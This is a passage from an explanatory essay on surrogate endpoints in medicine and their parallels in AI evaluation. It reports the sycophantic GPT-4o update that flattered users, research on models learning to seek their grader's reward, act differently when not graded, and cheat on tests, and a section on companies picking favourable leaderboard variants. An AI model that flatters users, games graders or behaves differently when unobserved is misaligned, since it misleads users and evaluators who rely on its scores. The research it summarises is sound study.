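A single drug can show causal failure, because it acts on the body, and extremal failure, because it can push a reading outside the range in which doctors studied it. ACCORD may have been an extremal failure. Regressional failure needs someone to choose among many drugs, and adversarial failure needs someone with a motive, such as a sponsor who chooses a flattering endpoint. CAST fits the scheme only partly, because causal failure doesn't explain the trial's excess deaths.

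Reinforcement learning can produce all four variants of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example of the adversarial variant is the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. A developer who trains a model on a reward likewise rewards a result without specifying how to achieve it. The term "adversarial" is a stretch for a program that has merely learned to print answers, but it fits better when a model can represent its grader and act on that representation.

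### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

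OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy at the time and decided to release the model because the metrics were good.

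The weakness in these A/B tests was their endpoint. They measured whether users liked the model, which was close to what the new reward had trained it to achieve, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased people at their expense. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the randomisation failed. OpenAI published no figures for the size of the effect, and its explanation of the cause was tentative. It promised to block future releases over qualitative concerns, even when A/B tests look good.

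### Traits that nobody rewarded

Sycophancy can also spread when the reward takes no account of whether the user is pleased. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let *s* be 1 if an output shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that one can read off from the output, the change in its frequency is

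ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between reinforcement and the trait. So a trait becomes more common whenever it tends to occur in the outputs that training reinforces, whether or not it helped them earn the reward.

Suppose 40 of 100 answers agree with the user and 30 of those are correct, while 20 of the other 60 are correct. A training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and that of each wrong answer by 0.8. The share that agrees with the user rises from 40% to 30 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 44%, although the reward depended only on correctness.

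Soubki and colleagues tested the idea by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, which was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They then tested the model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one, and the equation closely predicted the rise.

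A suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so a model that is bad at arithmetic gains by following it. The model in this experiment had only half a billion parameters, and one that could do the sums would gain much less. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in current systems. Soubki and colleagues suggest that the same process may contribute to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour in other areas.

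### Learning what the grader rewards

One trait that could spread in this way is attention to the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows their intentions, so developers can't tell the two apart by watching their behaviour in training.

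The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one experiment, one copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers did not put the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that it was being tested and respond to that.

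They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
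| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version might have absorbed the documents better. To test this, Højmark and colleagues used harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations. The model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training when the documents set the grader against users or developers, but the results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other. Better absorption is therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

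Reward hacking also seems to increase reward-seeking. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests.

These results also suggest a problem for alignment evaluations, which have graders too. A reward-seeking model may score well because it has worked out what the evaluation rewards, and then behave differently where nobody is grading. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a drug's effect doesn't depend on which endpoint the investigators chose.

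Reward-seeking may spread because it works across many kinds of task. Suppose training uses a thousand kinds. A trick that works on one kind is reinforced in a thousandth of the training, but working out what the grader checks can be reinforced in all of it. In a toy model, *Physics of RL* shows that reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the tasks are varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework similarly predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

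This is troubling because varied training is also the standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson from narrow data. But reward-seeking does not always follow from reinforcement learning. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. One negative result on a different model doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it leaves open which features of a training run matter.

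### How training finds a judge's rare mistakes

Developers often check an automated judge against human experts before using it to train a model. The experts usually label a sample of the model's ordinary outputs, and the developers trust the judge if it agrees with those labels. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, explain that this check can fail because the judge may be accurate on ordinary outputs but badly overrate a few rare ones, which a small sample will probably miss.

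Training then makes the rare outputs common. In an idealised form of the usual method, training on a judge's score *j* turns the original probability π(x) of an output into one proportional to

π(x) × e^(β j(x)),

where β measures how strongly the developers optimise. If the judge overrates a type of bad output by 1 point and scores everything else equally, training multiplies the odds of that type by e^β. Say the original model produces it once in 1,000 attempts. At β = 4 its share rises to about 5%, and at β = 8 to about 75%. Yet the judge's average error on the original model's outputs was only a thousandth of a point.

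Dandapanthula and colleagues propose a different way to choose outputs for expert labelling, called envelope sampling. It starts from a model optimised against the uncorrected judge and gives extra weight to that model's less common outputs. Experts therefore see the kinds of output that training might favour, and developers can correct the judge before the final training.

In one experiment, a language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A judge scored the notes for completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. The researchers corrected the judge's scoring instructions using eight labelled notes, chosen either from ordinary outputs or by envelope sampling, and then trained the model.

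| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected by envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The completeness score, which was the proxy, rose in both trained models. Envelope sampling mainly prevented harm, since its gain over the untrained model was only 0.007. A stronger language model rated quality in place of physicians, so the quality ratings used to judge the proxy were also a surrogate.

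In a second experiment, a model answered trivia questions with known answers after a user had expressed a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was originally wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the judge raised this to 37.7%. With 256 labels on ordinary outputs, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those outputs were correct answers that revealed no fault in the judge. With 256 labels from envelope sampling, it fell to 2.1%. The researchers calculated the effect of optimisation from the formula instead of training the model, so the experiment isolates the choice of labels but leaves out the complications of real training. The theory behind the method also assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which developers usually can't verify.

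These experiments illustrate a difference between drugs and training. A drug does not change in response to the surrogate, so one that harms one patient in 1,000 in a way the surrogate misses will go on harming about one in 1,000 similar patients. Training reinforces whatever the judge overrates, so it can turn a fault in one output in 1,000 into the model's usual behaviour. Doctors can therefore learn a good deal about a drug from a representative sample of patients, but a representative sample of a model's outputs before training is little evidence of whether a judge is safe to train on.

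## How to test whether a stand-in measure can be trusted

Checking a judge against human labels shows whether it scores individual outputs correctly, but not whether users will be better off when a change raises its score. Regulators have the same question about surrogates. Statisticians have studied it since the 1980s, first using data from single trials and later by comparing many trials.

### Prentice's criterion

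Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a measure deserves the name "surrogate" only if a test for an effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the real outcome. He turned this definition into a condition that researchers can compare with data:

λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the hazard of death at time t, x is the treatment group, and S is the patient's surrogate readings up to time t. In words, once we know a patient's readings, knowing their treatment doesn't help us predict their risk of death. The readings must also predict death, since otherwise a treatment could change them without affecting that risk.

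The on-or-off surrogate in the invented example of the surrogate paradox fails this test. Among patients whose surrogate was on, everyone survived without the drug but only half survived with it, so survival depended on treatment even among patients with the same reading.

The condition fails if a treatment affects the outcome in any way that the surrogate does not capture. A cancer drug might shrink tumours but have life-threatening side effects, in which case tumour size would not be a valid surrogate for survival. Prentice therefore defined surrogates relative to particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing drugs that lower it, but it is unlikely to be one for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

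Prentice's main example shows how hard the criterion is to meet. Researchers wanted to judge breast cancer screening by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer, because waiting for deaths takes years. The criterion requires that women without an advanced diagnosis have the same risk of dying from breast cancer whether or not they were screened, so "advanced" has to cover nearly every dangerous tumour. The same must hold for women with an advanced diagnosis, so the definition also has to be narrow enough to exclude tumours that screening caught early enough to make them less deadly.

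Verifying the criterion means showing that there is no difference, which takes a lot of data. Suppose 5,000 patients have the same surrogate reading, and half of them take a drug whose off-target effect raises their risk of death from 8% to 9%. A conventional test would miss this increase about three times in four, and the surrogate would appear to pass.

A small trial can also make a good surrogate look bad. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials in which advanced cancer was a valid surrogate. On average, the trials had 76% power to detect an effect on advanced cancer but only 37% to detect one on cancer deaths. Many would therefore have found a significant effect on the surrogate and none on deaths, a result that people sometimes take as proof that a surrogate has failed.

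Even unlimited data from one trial would not show whether a stand-in measure can be trusted, because randomisation doesn't ensure that patients with the same reading are comparable across treatment groups. A patient with low blood pressure on placebo may be naturally healthy, while one with the same reading on a drug may be a sicker person whose pressure the drug lowered. Their risks could differ even if the drug worked entirely through blood pressure. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes this as a failure to account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

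### Comparing effects across trials

Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) extended Prentice's proposals in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*. Two years later, they and their colleagues published a method that uses many trials. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a guide to software for such analyses, says researchers made this change because single trials had low power.

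For each trial, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the real outcome. They plot each trial as a point, with the surrogate effect on the horizontal axis and the outcome effect on the vertical. If the points lie close to a sloping line, the surrogate has trial-level surrogacy, meaning that effects on it predict effects on the outcome. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for. It runs from 0, for no linear relationship, to 1, for perfect prediction.

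A measure can predict which patients will do well, as glycated haemoglobin did before ACCORD, even if a treatment's effect on it doesn't predict the treatment's effect on survival. On a plot of diabetes trials, ACCORD would be a single point with a good effect on glycated haemoglobin and a bad one on survival.

Randomisation protects each point on the plot from confounding, but not the line through the points, because trials aren't randomly assigned their effects on the surrogate. Trials differ in their patients, drugs and follow-up, and any of these differences could affect the slope.

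Investigators also need to know how big an improvement in the surrogate to look for, which they can't learn from R². They can use the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts some benefit on the real outcome with a stated level of confidence. To find it, they draw a prediction interval around the line, showing where a new trial's effect on the outcome would probably fall, and look for the point where the interval no longer includes zero benefit.

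*Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* calculated this threshold for treatments aimed at individual tumours in patients whose cancer has spread to only a few places. Eighteen randomised trials reported both progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, and overall survival, the time until death from any cause. The correlation between the treatment effects on these two endpoints was 0.80 (R² = 0.64). The surrogate threshold effect was a hazard ratio of 0.79, so a new trial would have to reduce the hazard of progression or death by at least 21% before its investigators could predict longer survival. A treatment with a hazard ratio of 0.9 might delay the cancer's growth, but investigators could not predict from that result that it extends life. The threshold is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to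 0.87, and it was 0.58 among the nine trials that allowed up to five tumours.

A new treatment may also depart from the pattern of earlier trials. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) estimates the probability that a treatment which improves the surrogate in a new trial is actually harmful. The method measures how much the relationship between surrogate and outcome varied among completed trials, simulates many versions of the new trial with similar variation, and counts how often the treatment does harm. It assumes the new trial differs from the old ones about as much as they differ from one another, which is doubtful for a drug with a new mechanism.

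### How often cancer surrogates pass

Cancer researchers have tested many surrogates in this way, and most have done poorly. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) reviewed 18 articles on colorectal cancer, which contained 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates for overall survival. Only disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, consistently had strong evidence, with a median R² of 0.92 in patients whose cancer had not spread to distant organs. In patients whose cancer had spread, the median was 0.55 for progression-free survival and 0.33 for response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. An earlier review across cancers, reported in Healio's *Surrogate endpoints may not predict OS in oncology clinical trials* (2015), also found little correlation between surrogates and survival in most analyses.

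Whether a surrogate passes depends partly on who sets the standard. In *Predicting overall survival benefit in previously untreated, unresectable or metastatic melanoma*, progression-free survival had an R² of 0.66 by one statistical method and 0.55 by another. On one published scale, the first result is excellent and the second is good. Neither would meet the top standard of Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care. According to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, the institute considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the whole confidence interval for the correlation lies above 0.85, equivalent to an R² of 0.72.

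Agencies often accept surrogates without this kind of evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined selected cancer appraisals by NICE, which advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. These appraisals involved 37 possible surrogates, but the appraisal documents explicitly reported a measure of association for only six.

### Applying the test to AI evaluations

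Schultzberg applies the same method to AI products, plotting each change's effect on the evaluation score against its effect on users in an A/B test. Even if a benchmark ranks different models as people do, it may not predict whether a revised prompt that gains 2 points will help users.

Prentice's criterion is hard even to apply to AI evaluations. It requires the surrogate and the outcome to be measured in the same individual, but an evaluation scores replies to test tasks, while an A/B test measures outcomes in people. Trial-level surrogacy requires only the average effect of each change on the evaluation score and on the A/B test outcome.

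Schultzberg proves that the two properties are independent, so an evaluation can have either one without the other. The first half of the proof uses changes like these, all equally common:

| Change | Effect on evaluation score | Effect on user outcome | Outcome change per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| C | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | +2 | −1 | −0.5 |

Each change affects users only through the score, so Prentice's criterion holds for all four. But a team that sees a 2-point gain can't tell whether it has made change B, which helps users, or change D, which harms them. The score is useless for the decision because the effect of each point on user outcomes varies from one change to the next.

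For the other half, suppose every change shifts the score and the outcome by the same amount, but each person's score and outcome also contain separate random noise. The average effect on the score then predicts the average effect on the outcome perfectly. Prentice's criterion still fails, because a person's noisy score doesn't fully reflect what the change did, so knowing which version they received would help predict their outcome.

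### Ship, kill or test

Schultzberg's rule uses trial-level surrogacy to decide which changes need an A/B test. Let x be the measured gain on the evaluation, τ the unknown effect on users, and α the highest risk of error that the team will accept. The team ships the change if

P(τ ≤ 0 | x) ≤ α,

kills it if P(τ > 0 | x) ≤ α, and otherwise runs an A/B test. It estimates these probabilities from a log of earlier changes that it both evaluated and A/B tested. The rule assumes that the next change comes from the same population as those in the log, much as Hsiao and Parast assume about trials.

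In the paper's customer support example, the log contains 200 changes. Their true effects on the evaluation average 0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2. Their true effects on the share of problems resolved average 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The true R² is 0.6.

The team would see an R² below the true 0.6 because it measures both effects with error. The true evaluation effects have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so 80% of the observed variation is real. For the A/B tests, the true variance is 0.09 and error adds 0.09, so 50% is real. The apparent R² is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the team might wrongly discard a useful evaluation. Schultzberg's correction subtracts the known error variances before calculating R², but it requires the two errors to be uncorrelated. They could be correlated if a team scored the same user sessions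 in which it measured outcomes. In one simulation, an error correlation of 0.5 raised the corrected estimate from about 0.6 to 0.98.

With these numbers and a risk limit of 10%, the team should ship a change without an A/B test if it gains at least 2.94 points on the evaluation. Each additional point of measured gain predicts about 0.093 more points of resolved problems, so a gain of 2.94 predicts an improvement of 0.05 + 0.093 × (2.94 − 0.5), or about 0.28 points. The true effect varies around that prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22. Zero is therefore 1.28 standard deviations below the prediction, so under a normal distribution the true effect has a 10% chance of being negative. The 2.94-point cutoff is the surrogate threshold effect applied to software. By the same reasoning, the team should reject a change that loses more than 3.02 points on the evaluation.

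The next table gives the results for a stronger and a weaker relationship, still at 10% risk.

| True R² | Gain needed to ship | Shipped | Killed | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

A stand-in measure with an R² of 0.9 predicts its target about as well as disease-free survival predicts overall survival in colon cancer. The team would still have to run A/B tests on more than half of its changes, because most changes have effects close to zero and the sign of a small effect is hard to predict.

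These thresholds assume that the team knows the true relationship. With a risk limit of 5%, 20% of simulated teams with a log of 100 changes ended up with a rule that broke the limit, compared with 6% of those with a log of 400. The rule also considers only one outcome, so a team would need guardrail metrics to catch harm to other outcomes.

### Errors that more data does not fix

Adding test tasks reduces measurement noise but not a judge's bias. Suppose 63% of the old system's replies and 65% of the new system's replies are good, a true gain of 2 points. The judge passes 90% of good replies and rejects 95% of bad ones. If those rates hold for both systems, the measured gain is 1.7 points, which is slightly low but has the right sign.

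Now suppose the judge passes only 87% of the new system's good replies, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. It then passes 58.55% of the old system's replies and 58.30% of the new system's, so the new system appears 0.25 percentage points worse. Adding tasks would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. A judge that favours the new style could also make a worse system look better, and researchers have found that language models tend to rate their own writing more highly. The team can correct for these errors by having people label samples from both systems and measuring the judge's accuracy on each.

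Pooling different kinds of change can also make a score look predictive when it isn't. If prompt edits tend to raise both the score and the outcome, and model swaps tend to lower both, the two will correlate in the pooled data even if the score can't predict which prompt edits or which model swaps are better. In Schultzberg's example, R² is zero within each kind of change but 0.81 in the pooled data. Teams should therefore define their classes of change before they look at the data. The German framework for cancer surrogates similarly requires separate validation for each class of drug and each stage in the sequence of treatments.

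Some mixtures are harder to spot. In another simulation, one in five changes came from a hidden group whose scores were more weakly linked to outcomes. The team estimated the overall R² almost correctly, but 26% of the changes it shipped failed to help users, when the limit was 10%.

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of experiments on its headlines. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Across 183 tests, the corrected R² was 0.023. The threshold for shipping was a gain of 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100, so under the rule every headline had to go to an A/B test.

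That result is not very surprising, since a headline that withholds the point can attract more clicks than one that gives it away. It shows that the method can reject a precisely measured but irrelevant evaluation. But Upworthy is the paper's only real dataset, and the R² of 0.6 in the support example is an assumption, so the paper contains no real evaluation that predicts outcomes well enough to replace A/B tests.

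### Why the rule needs random audits

A team that follows the rule stops running A/B tests on the changes it ships. In the support example, it would learn about users' outcomes only for changes that scored between −3.02 and 2.94. If its developers later found ways to raise the score without helping users, the damage would be concentrated among high-scoring changes, whose outcomes nobody measures any more. Schultzberg proves that the remaining A/B tests are consistent with any failure rate among shipped changes, from 0% to 100%.

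In a simulation, true evaluation gains beyond 2 points began to reduce the benefit to users from the seventh round of development. The team kept shipping about 19 of every 150 candidate changes, but 31% of the shipped changes were now mistakes, three times the promised limit. An automatic monitor watching the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

The solution is to audit a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship by running an A/B test on each. The sample has to be random because developers might otherwise choose the changes they already doubted, which would not be representative. When the simulated team audited 40% of its shipped changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four rounds after the problem began. Audits don't have to delay a release, because the team can ship the change to most users and keep a small group on the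 old version. Psaty and colleagues proposed large trials after approval, which would serve the same purpose for drugs. How many changes to audit remains an open question, and 40% may be more than many teams would accept.

### Trials that measured the outcome itself

All of these methods depend on trials that measure both the stand-in and the real outcome, and such trials of AI tools are still uncommon. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran one with 16 experienced open-source programmers working on their own projects. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly chose whether the programmer could use AI. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. If METR had used their opinions as a surrogate for speed, it would have wrongly concluded that AI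 sped them up.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment with tools from late 2025. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% CI 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited ones took 4% less (95% CI 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain was larger. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that some programmers refused to take part, or withheld some tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a poor measure of productivity. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, so neither trial is a good guide to their current effect.

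A measure can be wrong about the average effect and still help to identify where the effect is larger, as the programmers' expectations may have done. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI made work 6% faster overall, but 12% faster on tasks where programmers had predicted a substantial benefit.

The same distinction matters for medical benchmarks. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, accuracy at naming the condition fell from 95% on the benchmark to 34% in use. Raman and colleagues break down the part of this drop that a better benchmark could have shown. Replacing doctors' descriptions with patients' own questions lowered accuracy to 83%, and moving from single questions to conversations lowered it to 64%.

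The trial also tested whether people chose the right kind of care, such as treating themselves at home or going to hospital. The models alone were right 56% of the time, and people using them 44%. On the benchmark, the models did much better at diagnosis than at choosing care, but people using them did better at choosing care than at diagnosis.

Abaluck and colleagues found a similar gap between opinion and outcome in a study of health workers, which Raman and colleagues also summarise. Advice from a language model led the workers to reconsider their diagnoses and the tests they ordered, and they preferred the notes written with its help. But the advice did not make them better at giving tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them.

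Raman and colleagues recommend that developers first test a medical model on real patients' conversations, then run behavioural studies or randomised trials to see what people do with its answers. Those trials could also show whether the benchmarks have trial-level surrogacy, which the 61-point gap does not rule out. If every 10-point gain on a benchmark reliably gave patients a 3-point gain, the benchmark would greatly overestimate how well the models work in use but would still be a good way to choose between them. Testing for such a relationship would require a series of trials with different models, each reporting both the benchmark score and patients' outcomes.

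## Deciding what caused a failure and which cases count

The methods in the previous section assume that the real outcome is known. With a cause-specific endpoint, someone has to read each patient's records and choose a cause of death, and someone has to decide which deaths to include. Both kinds of decision went wrong in a late-1970s trial of a gout drug that appeared for a time to prevent sudden death.

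### The Anturane Reinfarction Trial

Anturane was a brand of sulfinpyrazone, a drug that lowers uric acid and affects platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clots. Its manufacturer, Ciba-Geigy, hoped it would prevent second heart attacks. In 1975 the company began a blinded, placebo-controlled trial that enrolled more than 1,500 people 25 to 35 days after a heart attack. In *Data Quality*, Robert Temple recounts reviewing the results for the FDA.

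The most impressive result was for sudden deaths in the first six months, with 24 on placebo and 6 on Anturane. In groups of equal size, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 700 trials. An FDA advisory committee recommended approving the drug to prevent these deaths. But the planned endpoint was all cardiovascular deaths. Also, a drug that acts on platelets should mainly prevent heart attacks, and Anturane showed no sign of doing so.

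Under the trial's rules, a death counted as sudden if it came within 60 minutes of the first symptoms, or if nobody saw it, unless an autopsy showed a heart attack. To attribute a death to a heart attack, the reviewers needed two of three kinds of evidence: symptoms, blood enzymes and an electrocardiogram. A death at home after 61 minutes of chest pain might meet neither definition. The rules also didn't explain how to interpret autopsies, and nobody had tested the rules on sample cases.

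Temple compared the classifications with forms describing how each patient had died, which the company had left out of its first submission. One placebo patient had died about two hours after severe chest pain began, yet the reviewers had listed the death as sudden. Two other patients had nearly identical histories, and each had a second heart attack during the trial. The reviewers blamed the attack when the Anturane patient died 26 days later, but they called the placebo patient's death sudden even though it came only 20 days after the attack. Nearly all the apparent errors favoured the drug. After Temple had reviewed about half of the deaths, there were 18 early sudden deaths on placebo and 11 on Anturane. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four.

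Temple's own reading was also open to bias. He worked alone, knew which treatment each patient had taken, and concentrated on the early sudden deaths because they looked suspicious. So 18 against 11 is not a corrected result. The FDA concluded that the classification was unreliable and did not try to redo it. The two sets of figures are good evidence only that the result depended heavily on who read the records.

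The total for cardiac deaths had a separate fault, which was that the reported count left some patients out.

| Cardiac deaths | Placebo | Anturane | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 62 | 43 | 0.058 |
| Including patients excluded after death | 63 | 51 | Above 0.2 |
| Also including deaths in the first week of treatment or more than a week after stopping | 82 | 65 | 0.16 |

Somebody had removed nine patients from the analysis after they died, one on placebo and eight on Anturane. Three had not been taking their pills. The other six turned out to be ineligible, for instance because they had another illness or had joined too long after their heart attack. Temple calls the removals "to be blunt, ridiculous". A search for ineligible patients that starts with those who died will leave similar patients who survived in the analysis, so it can bias the result even though excluding ineligible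 patients can sound reasonable.

The last row still shows about a fifth fewer deaths on Anturane, so the drug may have helped a little, but the trial was too small to tell. The FDA turned the drug down in 1980. Temple never learned exactly how the bias arose, or whether the committee that classified the deaths was blinded.

### Biases in attributing deaths

Bias can also enter when doctors follow the rules in good faith. A study by William Black, David Haggstrom and Gilbert Welch named two such biases in trials of cancer screening (Dartmouth Medical School, 2002).

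Sticky-diagnosis bias makes screening look worse than it is. Screening finds more cancers, and once a patient has a cancer diagnosis, doctors tend to blame the cancer even when the patient dies of something else. Slippery-linkage bias, by contrast, makes screening look better than it is. If surgery for a cancer found by screening leads to a fatal heart attack months later, the doctor may record a heart death and miss its link to the screening.

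Suppose screening saves nobody, so each group has 50 true cancer deaths, and surgery prompted by screening kills five more people. If doctors wrongly blame cancer for six other deaths in the screened group and four in the control group, and record the five surgical deaths as heart disease, the trial will count 56 cancer deaths in the screened group and 54 in the control group. The cause-specific endpoint will then show two extra deaths in the screened group, although screening killed five people. With other numbers, it could overstate the harm instead.

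Such biases are possible wherever people assign causes, but they aren't always large. Due, Johansen and Gøtzsche (2006), in *Fungal infection-related mortality versus total mortality as an outcome*, looked for attribution bias in 30 trials of antifungal drugs in cancer patients. Of the 6,130 patients, 869 died, and the investigators attributed 220 of those deaths to fungal infection. If they had wrongly recorded some fungal deaths in the treated groups as something else, treated patients would appear to die of other causes more often than controls, but they did not. The relative risk of death from fungal infection was 0.57. Among patients who did not die of it, the relative risk of death from other causes was 0.95 (95% CI 0.82 to 1.09) across all trials and 0.90 in the unblinded trials, where bias seemed most likely.

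Due and colleagues concluded that fungal mortality seems reliable as a primary endpoint, but they wanted trials to report total mortality too. They had expected the risk of death from other causes to rise somewhat even without bias, because an effective drug saves some very ill patients from the fungal infection who then die of something else. They acknowledged that the confidence interval did not rule out a minor bias.

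That bias could still matter for the cause-specific result. If the treated and control groups were about equal in size, there were roughly 80 fungal deaths in the treated groups and 140 in the control groups. A relative risk of 1.09 for other causes could mean that about 30 fungal deaths in the treated groups were attributed to other causes. Counting them as fungal deaths would raise the relative risk of fungal death from 0.57 to about 0.79, and the drugs would still look useful but about half as effective.

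### Fixing the endpoint in advance

Naming the primary endpoint in advance does little to prevent bias in deciding which cases count unless the investigators also fix the rules for recognising that endpoint. For example, "sudden death" is ambiguous when a patient had chest pain for an hour before dying.

*A co-operative trial in the primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease* (Oliver, Heady and colleagues, 1978) describes a trial with firmer definitions, which tested the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate in healthy men. The investigators counted a heart attack as fatal if the man died within 28 days of its onset. If he died later, they assumed he had had a fresh attack. They admitted the cutoff was arbitrary, but it left reviewers little discretion. Both of Temple's matched patients died within 28 days of a second attack, so this rule would have put them in the same category.

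AI developers can break the same rule by waiting until they have seen the scores to choose which version of a model counts. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private variants there and published a score for only the one they released. The paper counted 27 variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

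To see how much luck affects scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling Arena, which runs the leaderboard. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the margins of error overlapped. That is true, but with a margin of about 21 points either way, the luckiest of 27 identical models would typically score about 20 points too high.

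Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users vote on the released model. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger gains, but Arena reasonably objected that these depended on the spread the researchers had chosen between variants. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Fresh votes correct for luck, and Arena promised to mark some scores as provisional until a model had 2,000 fresh votes. They don't correct for choosing the variant that best suits Arena's voters, whose preferences may differ from those of a company's other users. They also don't show how the unpublished variants scored, which Arena's first reply left out, to Willison's disappointment. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish the score of every variant a company submits.

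### Counting every case

In an intention-to-treat analysis, investigators count each patient in the group to which that patient was randomised, whatever happens afterwards. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* traces the idea to a 1941 report on a whooping cough vaccine. Some children in the vaccine group never had the injection because their families refused it. Joseph Bell, who ran the trial, kept them in that group for the comparison because removing them would have undone the random selection.

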